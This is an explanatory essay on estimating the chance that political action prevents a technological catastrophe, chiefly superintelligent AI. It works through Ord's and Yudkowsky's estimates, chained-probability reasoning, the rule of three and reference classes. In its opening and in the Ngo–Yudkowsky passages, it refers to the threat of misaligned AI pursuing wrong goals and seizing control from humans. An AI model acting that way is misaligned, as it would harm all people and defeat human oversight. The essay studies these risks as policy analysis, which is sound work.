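# How Likely Is Political Action to Prevent a Technological Catastrophe?

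## What the estimate claims and who makes it

Governments sometimes try to prevent a technology from causing a disaster. Political action includes the laws and treaties they use to do this, the enforcement of those rules, and the public pressure that often leads to them. It does not include a company's own decision to stop.

In recent years, the debate over whether political action can prevent a technological catastrophe has mostly been about advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers and writers expect that AI companies will eventually build a superintelligence, a system that outperforms every human at almost every mental task, and that it will kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Some of them also put the chance that politics will prevent this at only about one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The same question arises for engineered pathogens and any other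 technology that could do as much damage.

### The prevention probability

Suppose that a technology would cause a catastrophe if nobody took political action. The prevention probability, r, is the chance that political action averts the catastrophe in that situation. Let c be the chance of catastrophe without political action. Humanity can then survive because the catastrophe was never going to happen, which has probability 1 − c, or because it was going to happen and politics stopped it, which has probability c·r. Adding the two gives:

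survival = (1 − c) + c·r

A confident pessimist might set c at 0.95. The chance of survival is then 5.1% if r is 0.001, 6.0% if r is 0.01, and 24% if r is 0.2. Politics accounts for about a fiftieth of that chance when r is 0.001 and almost four fifths when r is 0.2. The rest comes from the possibility that the pessimist is wrong about the technology. The formula leaves out the chance that politics causes a catastrophe of its own, for example through a war over enforcement. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has to subtract it.

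The definition depends on knowing what would have happened without the action. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and a danger may shrink for reasons unrelated to policy. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who studies risks to humanity's survival, gives an example from climate change. Human efforts have lowered the risk by bringing emissions below the level that business as usual would have produced. Researchers have also found evidence that temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared. Ord points out that in this case nobody reduced the danger, which had been smaller all along. Only the cut in emissions could count towards r.

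Historical evidence is usually a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. Someone has to decide which cases are comparable, and the set they choose is called the reference class. That choice can affect the estimate more than the counting does. For example, the base rate of success among all treaties may be very different from the rate among attempts to stop a technology that rich companies and armies both wanted.

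### Adoption, efficacy and the effect of one campaign

The prevention probability, r, is the chance that a restriction is adopted multiplied by the chance that it works if adopted. Adoption means that one or more governments put the restriction into force. Efficacy means that the adopted restriction changes what developers build enough to avert the harm. With a 10% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of efficacy, r is 5%. For r to be 0.1% with the same chance of adoption, the restriction would have to fail 99 times in 100. Anyone who puts r at one in a thousand should therefore be able to say which of the two chances is so small. Both chances must also refer to the same restriction, because weak laws are easier to pass than strong ones. Multiplying the adoption chance of a weak law by the efficacy of a strict treaty doesn't give the prevention probability of either.

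Marginal contribution is a different quantity, which measures how much one campaign, donor or person changes r. If a campaign raises r from 5.0% to 5.1%, its marginal contribution is one in a thousand. With c at 0.95 and 8.3 billion people alive, that would save nearly eight million lives in expectation. If r itself were one in a thousand, all the world's campaigns, laws and treaties together would have only that chance of success. The claim that "politics has a one in a thousand chance" could therefore describe a very good campaign or a world in which political action is almost certain to fail, so readers need to know which quantity is meant.

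If governments hold a technology back for ten years and companies then build it in the same way, the delay only postpones the catastrophe. Redirecting a technology means that developers build something else, such as a safer design or a narrower system that lacks the dangerous capability. A delay adds to r only if something useful happens during it. If governments have a 20% chance of securing a ten-year pause, and researchers who would otherwise have failed have a 30% chance of making the technology safe within those ten years, the pause adds six percentage points to r.

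### Why a published probability of doom is not c

Many people have published a probability that AI will lead to catastrophe, often under the label "p(doom)". Using that figure as c in the formula is usually a mistake, because the forecaster has already allowed for some political response. In that case the published figure p equals c·(1 − r), so c is larger than p by an amount that depends on r, the quantity in dispute.

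In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, with about one in ten from AI that does not share human values. Aird (2020) lists both figures in a public database of such estimates. Ord's figures assume that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the growing risks, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher under business as usual. He compared the risk to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove in time. That implies a business-as-usual risk of roughly one in three, twice his overall estimate.

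On these numbers, the expected response averts about half of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Ord's value of r must be lower than half, because the response he has in mind includes technical research and restraint by companies as well as politics. His figures also cover all risks together rather than AI alone, and they count any collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers, as well as extinction. He warned that each of his estimates for particular risks could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird, in the commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought even that margin was too confident. Even with these caveats, Ord's picture is far from one in a thousand. The two would match only if politics made up about one five-hundredth of the total response.

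A low published figure is therefore poor evidence that political action is unnecessary, since the forecaster may have arrived at it by expecting political action to succeed. A very high figure is more informative, because if the forecaster has allowed for politics, r cannot be larger than the total chance of survival, 1 − p. Someone who puts the overall chance of doom at 90% could still believe that r is as high as 10%, but at 99.9%, r could be at most 0.1%.

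### Who has said what

The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In a written discussion in September 2021, he thought a government effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to delay a catastrophe significantly, but that nothing near that scale would happen before the catastrophe came. He therefore gave political action some efficacy but almost no chance of adoption. He later became slightly less pessimistic because advanced chips come from a single supply chain, and controlling it might take only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War.

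Yudkowsky's best-known statement came in a post on April 1, 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke. He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". (Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its makers intend.) He was mainly judging technical work. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts the post in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international treaty to shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty of that kind. Anything else would be a "sad little consolation prize" (quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). These remarks do not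 estimate the probability of success.

Yudkowsky did give one number when he told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the same newspaper, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that figure accounts for everything governments might do, r can be at most 0.5%, which falls between the two figures in dispute. But this is only an upper bound, and it comes from a remark to a journalist about his own chance of dying. Kraus considers such confidence premature, partly because visible disruptions on the way to superintelligence could alarm the public and push governments to act.

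In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on April 13, 2026, Yudkowsky sounds more hopeful about politics than he did before, though he still holds that anything short of a worldwide ban buys only a little time. He describes telling the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers that it would not protect anyone from data centers abroad, and says they then added a restriction on chip exports. He writes that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than he had once believed. He points to the slowing of nuclear proliferation as proof that such a thing "can be done", though not easily. He gives no probability that it will be done for AI, so it is impossible to tell whether his r has moved from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, or further, or at all.

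Other people in the same debate have given numbers that don't answer the question by themselves. A commenter in an online discussion of AI governance gave about 50% as the chance that "we'd be fine" without any coordination. Another participant asked whether "fine" meant bare survival or a nearly ideal future, and whether it covered AI alone or every risk. Even with that settled, the figure would estimate 1 − c and give no information about r. A different commenter thought that policy had a better than even chance "if tried seriously". That figure has to be multiplied by the chance of a serious attempt, and most pessimists doubt there will be one.

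In a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also from 2025, the reviewer gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents. This figure covers more than political success, because a global ban is only one of the reasons behind it. The others are that the approach might not work, that such agents might need consciousness, and that the industry might crash. Another figure in his calculation is much closer to r. He thinks that a misaligned AI would probably cause near misses before it could take over, and he gives a 60% chance that people would then shut the technology down. His overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is 2.6%, and without the shutdown step it would be about 6.5%.

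| Estimate | Figure | What it measures | What follows for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord in 2020, listed by Aird | about 1 in 6 | All existential risk over a century, after the expected response | Nothing on its own |
| Ord, business as usual | about 1 in 3 | The same risk without the added response | All responses together avert about half; politics accounts for part of that |
| Yudkowsky, reported by Kraus | 99.5% | One person's chance of dying because of AI | At most 0.5%, if the figure allows for politics |
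| Forum comment on coordination | about 50% | Being "fine" with no coordination | Nothing; it is an estimate of 1 − c |
| Forum comment on policy | over 50% | Success of policy if people try seriously | Depends on the chance of a serious attempt |
| Critical review, 2025 | 10% | Nobody builds superintelligent agents, for any reason | Little; a ban is one reason among several |
| Critical review, 2025 | 60% | Shutdown after near misses | Close to r, if governments do the shutting down |

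There is no known published derivation of the one-in-a-hundred or one-in-a-thousand estimates, though one may exist. The figures could be right without one, but anyone who wants to test them has to reconstruct the reasoning that could lead to them.

### Why a factor of ten matters

If c is 0.95, the difference between r = 0.001 and r = 0.01 changes the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, but it matters more to people deciding where to put money and careers. Suppose an organization can spend its budget on either political work, which would raise r by a tenth of its current value, or technical safety research, which would lower c by half a percentage point. If r is 1%, political work adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and technical work about 0.5. If r is 10%, political work adds about 0.95 points and technical work about 0.45. The two options are equally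 effective at r = 5%. These budget figures are invented, but with any similar figures the better choice changes at some value of r, and misjudging r by a factor of ten can easily lead someone to choose the worse option.

The example also assumes that effort raises r in proportion to r's current size, which may be false. If r is small because few people have tried, the first serious attempts could raise it by much more than a tenth. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues along these lines that AI safety already has more ideas than politicians willing to act on them. *Our current big stupid* says that almost every post about AI on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, analyzes AI systems, and that almost none work out what governments could do if 40% of the public came to fear losing control of AI. People who believe r is one in a thousand have little reason to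 do that work, and r may stay low partly because they don't do it.

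## Deriving the number from a chain of necessary steps

The most natural way to arrive at one in a thousand is to list everything that must go right for political action to work, give each item a probability, and multiply. Pessimists have already described most of these items, even if they haven't assigned them probabilities.

### Why a ban would be hard to achieve

The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky calls for in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* would have to cover every country. If Iceland alone allowed the necessary data centers, a company could still build the fatal system there.

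Many political campaigns can partly succeed. Activists who stop one coal-fired power plant keep some carbon dioxide out of the air even if every other plant stays open. Yudkowsky thinks campaigns against superintelligence can't partly succeed. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people, because the remaining researchers would still build superintelligence, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, since research doesn't slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

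Stopping one person or company would change little either. Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he tried to shut it down. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would take jobs elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, because Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, can sell everything it produces.

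Yudkowsky sees almost no value in short delays because he expects safety research to achieve so little in the time available. Someone who expects steady progress should see some value in partial measures.

Governments have reason to stay out of a ban, since each would prefer its rivals to stop while it carried on, and the companies with the most to lose can pay for lobbying against any law. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, from the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed how much effort various restrictions would take. Yudkowsky wrote that coordination gets harder the more countries it involves, the more completely they all have to take part, and the more their leaders and citizens dislike the idea. He rejected a comparison with the ban on chemical weapons, because people found those weapons awful and nobody got rich from them. He thought banning AI would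 be about as easy as banning advanced metal forging to stop anyone from getting ahead of the United States and China in making airplanes.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed that AI would be much harder to ban. He pointed out that chemical weapons had little military value, which was central to the deal to ban them, and that armies have still used them since. The ban on biological weapons went worse. After agreeing to it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history, and the United States couldn't tell for sure that it was doing so.

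Enforcement would be dangerous as well. Yudkowsky wants governments to gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If a country such as North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips and ignored every warning, he would want treaty members to destroy it with conventional weapons, even though North Korea could retaliate with nuclear ones. He doubts that it would, but treaty members would still have to be willing to take that risk, and other countries would have to believe that they were.

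The agreement would then have to last until somebody learned how to build superintelligence safely. If a ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 21% chance of surviving thirty.

### Multiplying seven guesses

These obstacles can be arranged as seven steps. Political leaders have to notice the danger, accept that it is real, pass laws at home, and reach an agreement with their rivals. Inspectors have to be able to verify compliance, governments have to enforce the rules against violators, and all of this has to happen in time. The first four steps make up adoption and the last three make up efficacy.

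If every step has the same chance of success, r is that chance raised to the seventh power.

| Chance of success at each step | r | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.16% | 1 in 610 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 128 |
| 0.6 | 2.8% | 1 in 36 |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 1 in 12 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 1 in 5 |

A chance of 0.4 at each step seems reasonable, perhaps even generous, for something as difficult as an agreement between rival powers. The argument is persuasive because it puts r close to one in a thousand even though no single step looks hopeless.

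The same table shows how little we can trust the result. An r of one in a thousand requires a chance of 0.37 at each step, and an r of one in a hundred requires 0.52. Nobody can tell by reflection whether the chance that leaders will accept a warning is 0.37 or 0.52, because both figures would feel like "it could go either way."

The analyst also chooses the number of steps, and that choice can change the estimate without any new evidence. If each step has even odds, five steps give 1 in 32 and ten give 1 in 1,024. An analyst could reach five by treating "notice" and "accept" as one step and "verify" and "enforce" as another, or ten by counting the two houses of Congress, the president and the Chinese leadership separately.

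Political scientists have argued about this kind of calculation for decades. In *Implementation* (1984; first edition 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky followed a federal economic development program in Oakland, California. They multiplied the probabilities of getting each approval that such a program needs, and in their subtitle they called it "amazing" that federal programs work at all. A program that needs 70 approvals has about an even chance of getting them all if each is 99% likely, and less than one chance in a thousand if each is 90% likely. Yet governments do carry out programs that need many approvals, so the model must be missing something.

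Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the model and concluded that its "proof" depended on its assumptions and computations. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and thought the model fitted only one special case of how governments implement policy. The seven-step argument also lacks an empirical basis, because nobody has measured how often leaders accept such warnings or how often inspectors could catch a secret AI project. A treaty between rivals is much harder to achieve than a development program in Oakland, and Alexander's criticism doesn't show that such treaties are likely, only that multiplying the probabilities is poor evidence of how unlikely they are.

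### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplication gives the right answer when each probability takes the earlier successes as given. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule is a theorem of probability, so any error must come from the list of steps or the numbers. Yudkowsky described the usual errors in 2016 and named them the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his description and replies to it.

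According to Yudkowsky, people often estimate the probability of a late step from how things look today, when they should imagine that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Even people who know this rarely adjust their estimates far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. They also overlook other ways of reaching a stage. Finally, people like to give middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look impossible, and a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more.

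Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each stage gives an overall chance of 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the later stages without considering what winning the earlier ones would imply about Trump. A candidate who has survived several stages is probably stronger than he first appeared.

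Trump's nomination alone can't prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), an online discussion of Silver's later apology, quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Business Insider, in *NATE SILVER*, reported that he admitted the early forecasts had no statistical model behind them. Even the corrected figures made Trump's nomination unlikely. If the seven-step argument underestimated r by the same factor, an r of 0.1% would become something between 0.2% and 0.8%.

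Yudkowsky also called jefftk's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. jefftk replied that the errors are real but that he hadn't made most of them. He says he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he gave a low probability to revival being too expensive, because a society that could do it at all would probably have very cheap computers. He says he saw only one serious route to success. He also says he wanted the answer to be favorable, since he was ready to sign up if it was. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine fully what a string of surprising successes would imply. His first version also had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

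He still thinks that dividing a question into steps is usually better than guessing the answer in one go. People regularly estimate this way what share of visitors will complete every stage on the way to a purchase, and he says these estimates do pretty well. That is a good defense of the method when someone can count how many people get through each stage, but there are no such counts for a treaty on superintelligence. He also notes that two bad examples are too few to tell whether the method generally helps or hurts.

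Low estimates of the danger from AI often come from multiplying the probabilities of several things that must all go wrong, and pessimists often reject these estimates as examples of the multiple-stage fallacy. Pessimists who do this can't consistently accept a tiny r based on seven guessed factors unless they explain why their own factors deserve more trust.

### When one step makes the next more likely

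A crisis could affect every step at once. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a serious AI disaster that alarms the whole world but leaves governments able to act. If it happens, each of the seven steps has a 0.9 chance of success. If it doesn't, each has a 0.4 chance. The correct calculation handles the two situations separately:

r = 0.1 × 0.9⁷ + 0.9 × 0.4⁷ = 0.0478 + 0.0015 ≈ 4.9%

Someone who estimated each step separately would give each a probability of 0.45, the average over the two situations. Multiplying the seven estimates gives 0.4%, which is too low by a factor of thirteen even though each estimate is accurate.

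The table shows what happens to the probabilities when they take the earlier successes into account.

| Step | Chance on its own | Chance if all earlier steps have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders notice | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| They accept the danger | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| They legislate | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Rivals agree | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Inspectors can verify | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Governments enforce | 0.45 | 0.83 |
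| All of it happens in time | 0.45 | 0.87 |

The right-hand column rises because each success is evidence that a crisis has occurred. Once leaders have noticed the danger and accepted it, the chance that there has been a crisis is 36%, up from 10%. Multiplying the probabilities in that column gives the correct 4.9%.

Almost all of this r comes from the possibility of a crisis, so it depends mainly on how likely a crisis is. With a 1% chance of one, r falls to about 0.6%, and with a 30% chance it rises to about 14%. It also depends on when the crisis comes. If the crisis came so late that the last step had only a 0.2 chance, with everything else as before, r would be about 1.2%.

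Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed on roughly this point. Ngo expected more and more compelling examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. He thought problems become easier to understand, publicize and solve as they get closer, and that this was a key reason so many past predictions of doom had failed. In his view, governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. But he concluded that the most useful interventions demanded too much to justify the optimism he began the debate with. He also thought Yudkowsky expected less from governments partly because Yudkowsky expected AI to advance faster, leaving less time for warnings to have any effect.

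One step can also make another less likely. Strict inspections take longer to negotiate, so a verifiable agreement may be less likely to arrive in time. A government that has passed a law at home may feel it has done enough. Where such effects dominate, simple multiplication overestimates r. Shared causes such as a crisis probably matter more, because they can raise or lower the odds of all seven steps together, but nobody has measured either effect.

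### Second attempts and shorter routes

The chain also assumes that one failure ends everything, but a bill that fails this year can come back next year. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) added repeated attempts and conditional probabilities to the original model and reached much more optimistic conclusions about implementation. She recommended persisting, combining several approvals into one package, using early approvals to make later ones more likely, and asking for less.

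Repeated attempts alone can raise r substantially. If each attempt at a step has a 0.4 chance and campaigners get three independent attempts at each of the first four steps, their chance of passing each of those steps rises to 0.78. If the last three steps stay at 0.4, r goes from 0.16% to 2.4%. This estimate is probably too high, since whatever defeats the first attempt often defeats the second, and a fast-moving technology may not leave time for a third. Asking for less also has a drawback, because a weaker restriction is less likely to avert the harm.

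Some routes might avoid several of the steps. For example, governments could try to control the production of advanced chips instead of supervising every company that uses them. Shulman made this point to Yudkowsky in 2021. He wrote that metal forging is fairly cheap and exists all over the world, while the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain that relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. One of ASML's most advanced machines has over 100,000 parts, many of them made by highly specialized suppliers.

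This argument made Yudkowsky slightly less pessimistic, but he still worried that other countries might copy the supply chain, perhaps by settling for chips one or two generations older. Stopping them could again require military threats against former allies. Shulman replied that China had spent tens of billions of dollars trying to build its own supply chain and had failed, although he thought it would be substantially more likely to succeed with a trillion. He expected that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the world would need between two and ten years to replace them, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable.

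Control over chips would therefore provide a delay of years, and only for as long as dangerous systems need a large number of advanced chips. Shulman said the problem "gets a lot worse" if they don't. The estimate dates from 2021, and any progress other countries have made since then shortens the delay.

Suppose this route has four steps, each with a 0.4 chance: a few governments accept the danger, agree among themselves, control the suppliers and act in time. The chance of completing all four is 2.6%, sixteen times the chance of completing seven steps at the same odds. If researchers have a 30% chance of using the delay to make the technology safe, the route contributes about 0.8 percentage points. The chance that at least one of the two routes works is then between 0.8% and 0.9%, depending on how much they overlap, so adding a single alternative raises r about fivefold.

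Adding too many routes can also distort the estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many ways for a thing to happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and ends up with a total that is far too high. Ten separate routes at 5% each would add up to 50%. If the true figure for each were 0.5%, the total would be only 5%, but few people would think to give such a low number to a route they had just described.

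The routes may also share a step. If they all require the American president to accept the danger, and there is a 2% chance of that, r can't exceed 2% however many routes there are. A pessimist can make a much better case from one very unlikely shared step than from seven steps that are each slightly less likely than not. Yudkowsky's position in 2021 was closer to this kind of argument, since he thought that governments would never make an effort on the necessary scale. Judging whether he was right requires evidence about governments, because multiplying probabilities can't settle it.

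### Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful argument for a tiny probability may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this for scientific reports on catastrophic risks. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

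P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure.

Serious mistakes are more common than that example assumes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study they cite found errors, mostly from rounding and transcription, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

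They also discuss a safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument depended on around 30 steps. A one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk was. Two researchers noticed and corrected the flaw after the accelerator had been running for five years, and they still found the risk to be extremely small.

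*Probing the Improbable* deals with disasters, but the formula works for any event, including the success of political action. Suppose that a pessimist's argument gives r = 0.001, that there is a 95% chance that the argument is sound, and that r would be 0.1 if it weren't. Then:

r = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00095 + 0.005 ≈ 0.6%

Most of the 0.6% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A 95% chance of soundness is also generous for an argument that rests on seven guesses about politics. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. The calculation here is trivial, but the model may have the wrong steps or ignore the connections between them, and the theory that political change follows a fixed sequence may be wrong.

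The correction matters only when the original estimate is very small. If the pessimist's argument had given 10%, a 5% chance of error would have left r at about 10%. The correction also applies only to the result of an argument, and someone who says "one in a thousand" may already have allowed for the argument being wrong. But if r would be 10% without the argument, they must be at least 99% sure that the argument is sound to reach a final figure of 0.1%.

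Independent arguments can justify more confidence. If two arguments both gave 0.1%, and each had a 5% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only one case in 400, and r would fall to about 0.12%. But the arguments would have to be independent, and two lists of steps that rely on the same low opinion of politicians would probably fail together.

Extreme optimism has the same problem. Suppose someone argues that governments are 99.9% certain to prevent the catastrophe, again with a 95% chance that the argument is sound and an r of 10% otherwise. The corrected figure is about 95%, so the chance that politics fails is 46 times as high as the argument implied. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole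 disaster. The chance that such an estimate is wrong must be enormously larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

The result of the correction depends heavily on what r would be if the argument failed.

| Chance that the argument for 0.1% is sound | r if the alternative is 1% | r if the alternative is 10% | r if the alternative is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0.15% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
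| 50% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 15% |

If the alternative figure is 1%, r stays below 1% even with serious doubts about the argument. If it is 30%, modest doubts are enough to push r above 1%. Because the alternative figure describes what to believe if the chain of steps is wrong, it has to come from other evidence, such as how often governments have restrained a dangerous technology in the past.

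## How many past cases would justify so small a number

If a historian found 20 technologies as dangerous as the one people now fear, and governments had failed to stop any of them, that record would still be compatible with a chance of prevention well above 1%. If governments had a 10% chance of success each time, they would have about a one in eight chance of failing all 20 times.

### The rule of three

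Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has never gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole surgery. They recommended the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit for an event's probability at about 3/n if it hasn't happened in n cases.

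To see where the shortcut comes from, let p be the chance of success in each case. If the cases are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The historian would need about 300 failures and no successes to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut only for more than 30 cases. For 20 failures it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 13.9%.

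Political failures are often not independent. Ten bills may fail in the same legislature because the same party opposes them all. Commenters raised this problem in response to *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010), a blog post that applies the rule to a proofreader who finds no errors in 20 pages. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clustering. If 300 failures came from 30 campaigns with ten attempts each, and the attempts within a campaign had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 55 independent failures. The upper limit would then be over 5% instead of 1%.

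### Best estimates and starting assumptions

An upper limit shows how high the chance could plausibly be, which is usually much higher than the best estimate. The oldest method for finding a best estimate is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

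For 0 successes in 20 cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. Statisticians call this kind of assumption a prior. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a success and half a failure to the count, and gives 2.4%.

| Failures, with no successes | 95% upper limit | Laplace's estimate | Jeffreys estimate |
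|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

A pessimist who only wants to justify a best estimate of 1% therefore needs between 50 and 100 failures, and one who wants to justify 0.1% needs between 500 and 1,000. Both ranges are lower than the rule of three requires, but still far above 20.

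Both priors are supposed to be neutral, yet one estimate is almost twice the other. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this disagreement is especially large when the event has never happened. A third supposedly neutral prior adds no imaginary cases, so its estimate is zero however short the record is. They also point out that these priors treat the rate as equally likely to be above or below 50%, which nobody would believe about most rare events.

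They recommend using what is already known. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on medical scans, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But doctors already know that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. With that rate as the starting point, the best estimate is 0.022% and the upper limit falls to 0.11%. A pessimist about politics could claim similar background knowledge, but the doctors had measured the old agent's risk in many patients.

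Using an upper limit as a best estimate can also mislead people who are trying to be careful. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a very rare metabolic disorder. About 13,000 babies had taken the test before her, and none had received a false positive. The rule of three puts the rate of false positives at no more than 0.023%, and using that figure gave Casey a 1.8% chance of being ill. A rate of zero would have made her illness certain. An estimate that used everything her father and his colleagues knew about the test put the chance at 5.3%, about three times the figure from the upper limit.

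Using zero as the probability of prevention makes political work appear worthless, while using the 13.9% upper limit values it about three times as highly as Laplace's estimate would justify. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the exaggeration grows when people combine several upper limits. For example, multiplying a 13.9% limit for adoption by a 13.9% limit for efficacy gives 1.9%, about nine times the product of the two Laplace estimates.

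The next table shows how much the starting assumption matters. It adds three people who have opinions before they see the 20 cases. Two hold their opinions as weakly as if they had seen ten earlier cases, and the third holds hers as firmly as if she had seen a thousand.

| Starting assumption | Estimate before | After 0 in 20 | After 1 in 20 | After 4 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 23% |
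| Jeffreys | 50% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 21% |
| Moderate, weakly held | 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 17% |
| Pessimist, weakly held | 0.1% | 0.03% | 3.4% | 13% |
| Pessimist, firmly held | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

After 20 failures, the moderate's and the weak pessimist's estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred. A single success brings them within a factor of two. The firm pessimist's estimate hardly changes, but she would have to explain where she got evidence equivalent to a thousand cases.

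One clear success can therefore change the estimate more than a long list of failures, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a given success belongs among the past cases.

### Which cases to count

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that people can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability may change with the classification. Philosophers had mostly treated this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of the problem, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. So even if the estimate of one in a thousand is a personal opinion, there is still the question of which cases should have shaped it.

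In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) quote an example from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, but a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

A technology that threatens human extinction gives the forecaster just as much choice. Here is how the rate might change as the class becomes narrower, with invented counts:

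| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Dangerous and very profitable technologies | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Technologies that only a global ban could stop | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Technologies that would otherwise have killed everyone | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

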